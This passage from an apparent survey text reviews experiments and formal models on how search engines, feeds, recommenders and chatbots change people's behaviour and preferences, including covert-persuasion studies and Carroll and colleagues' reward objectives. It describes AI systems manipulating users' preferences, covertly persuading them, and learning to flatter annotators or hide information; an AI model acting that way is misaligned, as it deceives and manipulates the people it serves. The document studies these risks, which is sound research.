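An experiment can also give people no chance to learn. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranges search results before the user sees them, assigning an arrangement at random for each new search. Eighty-five people used it between September 2023 and January 2024, and the analysis covers 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

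Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell to 24%. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Some searches bring up a box of products from Google's own shopping service. On those searches, putting advertisements and the box above the results and moving the first result down one place together cut its clicks by 66%. The extension couldn't add anything to a page, so the team hid the advertisements and the box for some searches and used those as the baseline.

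The question came from a dispute in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's shopping service over rival price-comparison sites. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how their figures could apply to such a case. If 80% of a rival's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and Google can divert 53% of those visitors' clicks, then Google can redirect $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.53$, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

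This is a frozen-policy comparison. Users trust the first result because it has usually been the best one, and a new random arrangement for each search gives them no chance to learn otherwise. The estimate depends on users not learning, because the analysis assumes that the arrangement in one search doesn't affect clicks in the next. The team therefore kept the changes small and dropped each participant's first four days of data, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour. An earlier Bing experiment in the Commission's case ended after a week because users reacted to the drop in quality.

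Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the conditions under which a position effect is a lower bound on performative power. One condition is that users don't affect each other. Even then, a permanent swap might not cause the same 19-point loss as a single swap. If Google demoted the best result for a year, people might learn to look further down the page, or the demoted site might close. The 85 participants were acquaintances and contacts of the researchers, not a representative sample.

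Netflix has run a much larger experiment with a similar limitation. It altered the recommendations of eight groups of about a million users each for five weeks (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*). Each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows or films, in place of other titles chosen at random.

The experiment measured *diversion ratios*, which describe where viewing goes when a title becomes less prominent. If the demoted titles lose 100 viewings and one comedy gains 5, the ratio for that comedy is 5%. People who watch nothing instead count as a diversion too. Let $P_k(g)$ be the chance that someone watches title $k$ when Netflix demotes the titles in set $g$, and $P_k(\varnothing)$ the chance when it demotes none. The ratio is

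$$D_{g \to k} = \frac{P_k(g) - P_k(\varnothing)}{-\sum_{j \in g}\big(P_j(g) - P_j(\varnothing)\big)}.$$

Zielnicki and colleagues used these ratios to test a model of viewers' choices, which they had fitted separately. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results. They then used data from about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025 to simulate how other ways of recommending titles would change engagement, the chance that a user watches something on a given day. In the simulations, going back to the type of algorithm that Netflix used ten years earlier lowered engagement by 4%, recommending the most popular titles to everyone lowered it by 12%, and recommending titles at random lowered it by 16%.

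No viewer in the experiment had random recommendations, so the 16% depends on the model. In the model, viewers' tastes change with what they have watched, but a recommendation always adds the same amount to a given title's appeal. Lucas's objection to economic forecasts applies here. People pay attention to Netflix's suggestions because the suggestions are usually good, and after a year of random ones they might ignore the homepage and search by name. The loss would then be smaller than 16%, though it would be larger if they cancelled their subscriptions.

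The five-week Netflix experiment can't settle this, because its changes to recommendations were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests and gave viewers little reason to form new habits. It also can't show how studios would change what they make if Netflix changed its recommender for everyone.

### Switching a feed on and off

A social media algorithm can keep affecting people after it is turned off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 experiment in which they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks.

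Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active and more conservative in some of their views. According to Gauthier and colleagues, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their feelings towards the other side didn't measurably change. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effects on opinion.

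The accounts people follow help explain this asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the activists' posts kept appearing after the algorithm was switched off. An experiment that only removes the algorithm can therefore make it look harmless. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms switched the algorithm off and found no political effects, as one would expect if most of its influence had already happened.

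The asymmetry may also exist because the two switches involved different people. Those who started on the chronological feed had presumably chosen it, and they may have been easier to influence or had less exposure to the activists.

Some responses to a feed don't last. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), users who saw fewer hostile partisan posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness while using the feed, and users who saw more reported increases of about the same size. Neither change was detectable after the experiment. Both groups opened the platform about as often as the control groups, so a company that tracked only visits would have missed these emotional changes.

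Both experiments let individual users respond while the rest of the platform stayed the same, so neither could show how people who write hostile or activist posts would react if their audience shrank across the whole platform at once.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates interventions applied to all users at once. Giving every user a chronological feed lowered engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although engagement rose in about a third of the simulated months. But the simulated users could see only prominent accounts they had already retweeted. The simulation therefore leaves out the discovery of new accounts, through which the algorithm had its lasting effect in the X experiment.

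Effects over years are just as hard to measure by experiment. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) followed three changes to Facebook's ranking for up to four years. The changes applied across the platform, so there was no control group. The study used the period before each change to predict how much political content users would have seen without it. The estimated effect on the volume of political posts was under 1% over every period, and became statistically significant only after three years.

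This approach captures the reactions of publishers, politicians and users together, which no experiment on individual users can do. But researchers must forecast what would have happened without the change. Adjusting for the calendar and for overall activity helps, but over four years a 1% error in the forecast would be as large as the estimated effect.

### Conversations that people choose and conversations they are assigned

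Experiments on persuasion by chatbots usually assign people to a conversation, and the assignment can matter more than what the chatbot argues. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Everyone who takes part in an assigned conversation receives the message, but outside an experiment people decide what to ask a chatbot about, and most may never raise the subject.

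Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared the two situations directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

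| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The covert arm is an adaptive comparison because people could choose their topics and adjust how they used the chatbot over eight weeks. The open conversation measures the immediate response of people who had little choice of subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users listen to an argument.

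The averages don't show why the covert effect was so small. The covert arguments may have been as persuasive as the open ones but reached only about one user in twenty, or they may have reached everyone but been about a twentieth as persuasive. A chatbot that brought up politics more often would be much more influential in the first case, but might gain little influence in the second.

Timing could also explain part of the gap, because opinions tend to drift back after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in Britain discussed political issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, it would be 8 or 9 points after a month. That is still much more than 1 point, so fading alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

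An eight-week experiment with a few thousand people cannot show what would happen if a popular chatbot argued for the same policy with all its users for years. Users might repeat the arguments to friends who don't use the chatbot. Campaigners against the policy would have time to respond. If users learned of the slant, they might distrust the chatbot or switch to another, and an experiment that keeps the slant secret can't measure that reaction.

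## Measuring impact when people's preferences change

One openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. That figure measures how far opinion moved, but not whether people are better off. For the courier, we could answer that question by comparing earnings, because it prefers earning 20 to earning 13 with or without the fleet. When an AI changes what a person wants, the answer can depend on which of her preferences we use, because her old ones may favour the world without the AI and her new ones the world with it.

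### Preferences as part of the state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* for such cases. It adds a variable $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which covers whatever affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

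gives the chances of the next state of the world and the next state of the person together, so one action by the AI can change both. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, which can score any step, even one at which the person was in a different state. A sober man can score what he does when drunk.

An AI with policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

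where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always does nothing and $H$ is the number of steps. This is the inaction baseline applied to a mind instead of a room, and the comparison is adaptive. The definition gives only a yes or a no, so the slightest difference counts, and so does influence that nobody intended.

Adding $\theta$ to the state solves the formal problem of non-stationarity here, just as adding the courier's estimates did earlier, but someone still has to decide which value of $\theta$ to use when scoring each step.

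### One push, scored by different preferences

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. His two reward functions are as follows.

| Bob's preferences | AI does nothing | AI pushes conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer's | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The original Bob scores the first push at −100, but after it he is a believer and scores every later push at 100. Over $H$ steps, constant pushing earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ and doing nothing earns $10H$. Over two steps, pushing earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three, pushing earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. The AI therefore does best by converting Bob over any horizon longer than two steps. The totals for ten steps depend on who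 scores them.

| AI's policy | Original preferences | Believer's preferences | Preferences at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never push | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always push | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Defending the last column on the grounds that Bob really is happier as a believer assumes that 100 points from a believer are worth the same as 100 points from the man he used to be. Carroll and colleagues note that this assumption is contested. Harsher scores from the original Bob don't resolve the problem either. If he scored the first push at −1,000, pushing would still score higher over 13 steps or more, and the believer could raise his own scores in reply.

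Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts with his original outlook, but if he starts as a believer, the highest-scoring policy is to keep pushing forever. If he then lost his faith by chance, the AI would convert him back, even though he would now object. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because a believer will ask the AI to continue.

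Serving a person's initial preferences can also go against what they later want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, even as he scores each step at −10.

We can't determine from the numbers alone which preferences deserve priority. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same structure and scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when tired, but when energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would protect Bob's original preferences but side with Diana's energised ones. No formula that uses only the states, actions and scores can give both answers.

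### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the yardstick. In the third column below, Bob starts with his original outlook and the AI has at least three steps.

| Objective | How it scores the AI | With Bob | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Pushes | Rewards making people easier to please |
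| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Pushes | Ignores all earlier preferences, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | By the preferences at the start | Does nothing | Can lock preferences in, or make the person miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | By the preferences the person would have had at that step under inaction | Does nothing | Gives up on improving on natural change, and still makes Derek a poet |
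| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but allows only policies that leave preferences to evolve as under inaction | Does nothing | Forbids helpful influence too, and often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, looking one step ahead | Does nothing | Favours clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Someone has to make the selection, and the AI may still push people away from it |
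| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have | Does nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. A recommender trained on clicks over time uses something like real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Language models often learn from annotators who judge a finished answer, which is close to final reward and creates an incentive to flatter the annotator or hide information. Learning a user's preferences once and then training on them resembles initial reward. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed at the start.

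The last objective in the table comes closest to a general test of whether influence is good. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable $\theta$ scores it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

ParetoUD then picks a policy from this set such that no other policy in the set is at least as good according to every $\theta$ and better according to at least one.

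An AI can pass the test even if it changes people's preferences. Suppose a pupil scores a maths lesson at 1 and no lesson at 0, but lessons would teach her to enjoy maths, and she would then score them at 5. She prefers lessons both before and after the change, so the tutor passes. Bob's AI fails because each push lowers the total by 110 under his original preferences. Diana's trainer fails for the same reason, although many people would welcome it.

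The test is stricter than it looks because "reachable" includes versions of the pupil that the tutor could create but never would. If extreme manipulation could make her hate maths, that version of her must also approve of the lessons. An AI that could change a person in more ways is allowed fewer actions, because more versions of that person must approve of them.

### Longer and shorter horizons

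Converting Bob brings a gain only from the third step, so it might seem safer to make the AI short-sighted. A longer horizon does give an AI more to gain from influence, because some kinds of influence take many steps to carry out, and others lower satisfaction at first and raise it later. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a person who has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If average long-run satisfaction is higher after the change, an AI that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

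But a longer horizon can also reveal the harm that influence does, as with clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader gets a value of 5 from a visit with proper news and 8 from a visit with clickbait, but after seeing clickbait once she trusts the site less and gets only 2 from every later visit. A system that plans for only one visit serves clickbait. Over ten visits, clickbait at the start gives $8 + 9 \times 2 = 26$ and news throughout gives 50. The best plan is nine visits of news and then clickbait on the last, for 53, because there are no later visits for the lost trust to affect. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

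The measurement also has a time horizon, which can change the result. Compared with news, clickbait produces a gain of 3 over one visit but a loss of 24 over ten visits.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Everything so far assumes we know a person's reward functions and how they change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had earlier tried to estimate preference shifts before a platform deploys a new recommender, using data the platform already has.

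The data are the *slates*, or lists of items, that users saw and the items they picked. Clicks alone are ambiguous. A user may click on football because she loves it or because the slate contained little else. Similarly, Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of the sleep reminders to a change in what the platform offered. To separate taste from supply, one needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how people pick from a slate:

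$$P(x \mid s, u) \;\propto\; P_s(x)\, e^{\beta\, x^{\top} u}.$$

Here $u$ is a list of numbers representing the user's preferences, $x$ is a similar list for an item, and $x^{\top}u$ is how much the item engages her. $P_s(x)$ is the item's share of the slate $s$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks what she likes best.

A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability for each set of preferences she might have now. The choice model uses these probabilities to predict her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the real choices. Nobody observes the preferences, and different preferences can in principle produce the same choices, so predicting choices well doesn't guarantee that the inferred preferences are right.

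To simulate an untried recommender, the analyst starts from a user's real history. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender produces a slate, and the computer draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities. The analyst adds the slate and choice to the user's history and repeats the cycle. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how the user's preferences would evolve.

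This forecast starts from a user whose preferences the old recommender has already changed. To estimate how they would have developed without it, a second network infers her initial preferences from her later choices, and a third simulates how they would change from there under a different recommender. In tests, these predictions were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

### Scoring a recommender by safe shifts

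Carroll and colleagues name a few preference changes they are willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and measure the departure from those rather than trying to define a bad change. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the *natural preference shift*, which is how her preferences would have changed without the system's influence. Ideally, this would describe a user who could see all the content and choose freely. In practice, the researchers substitute a user who gets random recommendations.

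The departure is the difference between how much the chosen items engage the actual user and how much they would have engaged her with the safe preferences:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

If a recommender has turned a fan of nature films into a boxing fan, she now enjoys boxing but her safe self would not, so $D$ is large.

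The test used simulated users, because real people's preferences aren't available to check the answers against. The simulation represents preferences and items as directions on a circle. Users start with preferences near 130° and adjust them towards what they expect to see more of. Users whose preferences are near 80°, and especially near 270°, choose more consistently, which lets a recommender engage them more. Carroll and colleagues simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using three quarters for training and the rest to check predictions.

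They compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They also tested a penalised version of each, whose objective gave equal weight to engagement measured by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The next table shows the average totals over 1,000 histories. The last column is $D$ for natural shifts, which is the first score minus the third.

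| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Departure from natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and concentrated users' preferences in one region of the circle. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial or natural preferences. The penalty removed most of this shift in preferences but cut engagement by 30%. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as reinforcement learning, but less strongly.

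$D$ can be negative, so it isn't a true distance. For penalised reinforcement learning, the departure from initial preferences is $5.28 - 6.21 = -0.93$. The chosen items would have pleased users with their initial preferences more than they pleased the actual users, whose preferences had still changed. $D$ could therefore be zero even when preferences have changed.

### When the user model has to be learned

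Those results came from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users change, but a real platform would have to rely on the learned model for both. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained recommenders on the learned model and checked them against the true users. Penalised training lost little, scoring 5.48 by current preferences, 5.61 by initial preferences and 4.43 by natural preferences.

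Measurement suffered more. Subtracting the scores again gives the true departure from natural preferences and the departure that the learned model reports.

| Reinforcement learner | True departure | Estimated departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the learned model | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 0.71 | 1.54 |
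| Penalised, trained on the learned model | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The estimates correctly put both unpenalised recommenders well above both penalised ones, which is enough to choose between the two types. But they measure impact poorly. They understate the two large departures by between 39% and 59%, overstate the two small ones, and reverse the order within each pair. An auditor could therefore tell a large departure from a small one but not say how large it was.

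Real conditions would probably be harder. In half of the simulated data, the old recommender had shown the random slate 80% of the time, so the data included plenty of users in nearly natural conditions. Few platforms have such data. The method still worked with a moderately wrong choice model, but did worse as the errors grew. Platforms can observe users' choices, and poor predictions of those choices gave some warning of this.

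### Is natural change a good baseline?

A random recommender still changes users' preferences. In the simulation, users shown random slates drifted from near 130° towards 80°, because they too adapted to what they saw. A system that kept their preferences exactly as they were would therefore have counted as departing from natural change. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites evidence that people closely follow even random recommendations.

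Other stand-ins for inaction have similar problems. Carroll and colleagues count the Twitter study's unranked feed as an attempt to approximate inaction. But a person's preferences would develop differently with a chronological feed, a random feed or no feed at all, so anyone reporting an impact figure should state which baseline they used.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence that people's preferences change with age, scarcity, the tools they use and the choices they have already made. Asking about preferences can also change them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A baseline questionnaire is therefore a small intervention, so both groups in an experiment need to answer it.

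*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that values drift with culture and generations and can shift abruptly when conditions change. If the baseline leaves these changes out, they will be wrongly counted as the AI's impact. But if most people use the AI, it causes some of the drift itself, and it indirectly affects even people who avoid it.

Even a perfect estimate of natural change would describe only what would have happened without the AI, which may be bad. If an AI talks a man out of a slowly developing gambling addiction, it departs from his natural path, so the constrained objective forbids it. Natural-shift reward scores the AI by the wishes of the gambler he would have become. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, and that many people regard this as legitimate. Distance from the natural path therefore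 can't measure harm, but it can flag cases for closer inspection, which is how Carroll and colleagues presented it in 2022.

### Users who resist

The simulated users adapt to the recommender without noticing. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study users who watch their own opinions and click less when they have drifted. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. After a click, the new opinion is

$$\alpha x_0 + \beta \bar{x} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, u,$$

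where $x_0$ is the user's original opinion, $\bar{x}$ is the average opinion of the people who influence her, and $u$ is now the position of the recommended item. Without a click, the last term drops out and the other two weights grow in proportion to fill its place. A *reactive* user clicks with some probability and divides that probability by a fixed factor whenever her opinion is more than a set tolerance from where it began.

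If constant clicking would move a reactive user beyond the tolerance, her clicking falls to zero in the long run. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4, $\beta$ is 0.2, everyone starts at 0 and the platform always recommends items at 1. A user who clicks every time settles at 0.5. A reactive user with no social ties goes back to 0. If her only social ties are to friends who click every time, they settle at 0.5 and she settles at $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5$, or about 0.17. The recommender still moves her a third as far as it moves her friends, because they influence her even after she stops clicking.

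By resisting, she also gives up whatever she enjoyed on the platform. In the model, a user puts weight $\lambda$ on consuming content and $1 - \lambda$ on keeping her original opinion. With these numbers and a benefit of 1 per click, resisting is better in the long run only if $\lambda$ is below 0.25. If we measured only opinion drift, we would find a small impact on the resister and overlook the content she gave up to limit that drift.

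The model treats the user's original opinion as the right one, as the initial-reward measure does, but here the user applies that standard herself. A user who changes her mind after reading a good argument therefore counts as worse off.

### Language models and people's values

Tests on real users have to separate a change in values from ordinary inconsistency. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses this problem for AI systems trained on people's moral judgements, which are unstable over time. Suppose a person's answers vary at random with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two of her answers then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a shift of half a point could easily be noise. If the difference is averaged over 200 people, its standard deviation falls to about 0.1. Experiments can therefore detect influence on groups far more easily than on any one person,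 but most of the eight objectives require knowing what a particular person wants.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether AI models influence people without trying to persuade them. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner prefers to stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to help people think and never to recommend anything. The remaining 50 people read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, all participants read a set of short portraits, each expressing some value, and rated from 1 to 6 how well each portrait described them.

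Talking with an AI shifted people's priorities towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points relative to the readers. Most of the change came from people rating values such as achievement and power higher, and they did not report caring much less about others. After the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference was between −0.06 and 0.08 points. How much people liked or trusted the model didn't predict how much their priorities shifted.

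This is the effect of conversation compared with reading AI-written text, so it excludes any effect of the text itself. The conversations also took about four minutes longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of conversation from that of the extra time. A shift that fades before the next task can still matter, because someone could accept the job in another city while it lasts.

Deliberate persuasion had a more lasting effect in a smaller experiment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The table shows average ratings on a nine-point scale.

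| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| A more lenient judgement | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings don't differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation. The persuasive chatbot argued towards the middle of the scale unless the first rating was exactly there. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people are asked again, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

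The two experiments differ in what participants judged as well as in the chatbot's instructions. Teng and colleagues' participants rated the same acts each time and might have remembered their revised answers, while Rahman and colleagues' participants faced a new dilemma. A lasting change in how someone judges one act doesn't show that their values have changed in general.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations, some a model that had their answers to an initial survey, and some an ordinary model. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, but several of the changes in how people dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use. A developer that only compared a model with a new memory feature to the ordinary model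 would miss those changes, because they occurred in both groups.

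## Dividing an effect between the AI and the agents that respond to it

In a simulated intensive-care ward, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician accepts or overrides each recommendation, and the patient dies. Suppose a different recommendation early on would probably have saved him. The alternative may have been a better treatment, or so odd that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen a good one herself. The total effect could be the same in both cases, but only the first counts against the AI's actual choice.

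Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate the two. An *agent-specific effect* is the part of an action's effect that passes through the later actions of chosen agents. Let $a_0$ be the action the AI took, $a$ the alternative, $Y$ the outcome and $N$ the chosen agents, here the clinician alone. The calculation uses three versions of events:

- The AI takes $a$ and everyone responds. This version supplies the clinician's later actions.
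- The AI takes $a_0$, as it really did. This supplies the later actions of everyone else, including the AI.
- The AI takes $a_0$, but the clinician acts as in the first version and everyone else as in the second.

The effect is the expected outcome of the third version minus the actual outcome:

$$\text{ASE}^{N} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a_0,\, A^{N}_{a},\, A^{-N}_{a_0})\big] - Y(a_0).$$

$A^{N}_{a}$ stands for what the chosen agents would do after $a$, and $A^{-N}_{a_0}$ for what the others did after $a_0$.

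An older method, the path-specific effect, uses only two versions. It shows the clinician the alternative recommendation but leaves the patient's treatment as it was. If she ignores recommendations and takes over whenever the patient looks critical, this method always gives zero, because it never lets the alternative treatment change the patient's condition. Letting the condition change fixes this, but the method can then give a nonzero effect for the clinician even if she never overrides anything.

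### Why the state part runs backwards

The rest of the effect passes through the state of the world. Suppose the courier still earns 20 on a clear main road, 8 on a congested one and 13 on the back road, but now checks a live traffic report every morning.

One morning the fleet congests the main road, so the courier takes the back road and earns 13. Keeping the fleet away would have raised the courier's earnings by 7, to 20.

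The part of the effect that passes through the courier is the change in its earnings when it moves to the main road, as if the fleet were away, but the congestion stays. It earns 8 there instead of 13, so this part is −5. We could try to measure the other part by clearing the main road and keeping the courier on the back road. It still earns 13, so this part is 0. The two parts add up to −5 instead of 7, because clearing the main road helps the courier only if it uses that road.

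*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) solves this by measuring the state part in reverse. Start from the world without the fleet, where the courier earns 20 on a clear main road, and put the congestion back without letting the courier react. Its earnings fall to 8, a change of −12. Then

$$\text{total effect} = \text{agent part} - \text{reversed state part} = -5 - (-12) = 7.$$

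This always works, because both parts use the same intermediate world, with the courier on a congested main road, and it cancels.

However, the split depends on which world the analyst starts from. Suppose the fleet had stayed away and the analyst wants to know how it would have affected the courier. The total effect is now −7. If the analyst first moves the courier to the back road while the main road is clear, the courier loses 7, and congesting the main road afterward adds no loss. The whole loss therefore appears to come from the courier's decision, although that decision saved it 5 compared with staying on the congested main road. Averaging this order with the one that congests the road first assigns 6 of the loss to the road and 1 to the courier. Anyone who reports such a split should say which world it starts from.

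In one of the simulated sepsis cases, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. Overriding it would have given a 0.82 probability of success. Of that 0.82, 0.374 passes through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 0.446 through the patient's condition. The method can also divide the 0.446 among the patient's later states, according to how much knowing each state would reduce the uncertainty about this part of the effect. Nearly all of it goes to the state at step 13.

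### Sharing the agent part among several agents

The separate effects of the clinician and the AI may not add up to their joint effect. In the sepsis experiments, the gap reached 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that adds the agents one at a time and averages each one's contribution over every possible order.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) also uses the Shapley value to find which steps caused a language-model agent to fail. In a test case, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when rerun. Rerunning one step while the other stays faulty lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, a drop of 0.7. Adding the drops for the two steps gives 1.4, but rerunning both steps lowers the chance of failure only to 0.09, a drop of 0.91. This is because once one step has been rerun, rerunning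 the other lowers the chance by just $0.3 - 0.09 = 0.21$. The Shapley value averages 0.7 and 0.21 to give each step 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for a third step that played no part.

### What the data cannot settle

All of these calculations depend on what would have happened to the same patient with the same luck, which nobody can determine from records alone. Suppose half of patients survive on drug A and 80% on drug B, and a patient has died on drug A. If everyone who dies on B would also have died on A, the chance that B would have saved him is 60%. If everyone who dies on B would have survived on A, the chance is 100%. Nobody takes both drugs for the same illness at the same moment, so records from any number of patients would fit both answers.

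Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between them by assuming *noise monotonicity*. Each outcome depends on the known circumstances $x$ and a hidden random number $u$, and the possible outcomes have a fixed order. A higher $u$ must never give a lower outcome, whatever the circumstances:

$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, u_1) \preceq f(x, u_2) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

In the drug example this gives 60%, because the unluckiest fifth of patients die on either drug. The assumption rules out one patient surviving only on A while another survives only on B, which is fairly common in medicine. Any set of observed probabilities fits some model that makes this assumption, so the data can't refute it either. The method also assumes that the random influences on different variables are independent, which would be false if a clinician overrode the AI because of a symptom that nobody records.

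### Results in simulation

*Agent-Specific Effects* examined 100 failed treatments at each of several levels of the clinician's trust in the AI. It found 9,197 alternative actions, by the AI or the clinician, that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternatives had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. Many recommendations that would have saved the patient would therefore have worked largely by changing what the clinician did. When the clinician trusted the AI completely, the effect through her correctly fell to zero, but the path-specific method still reported an effect.

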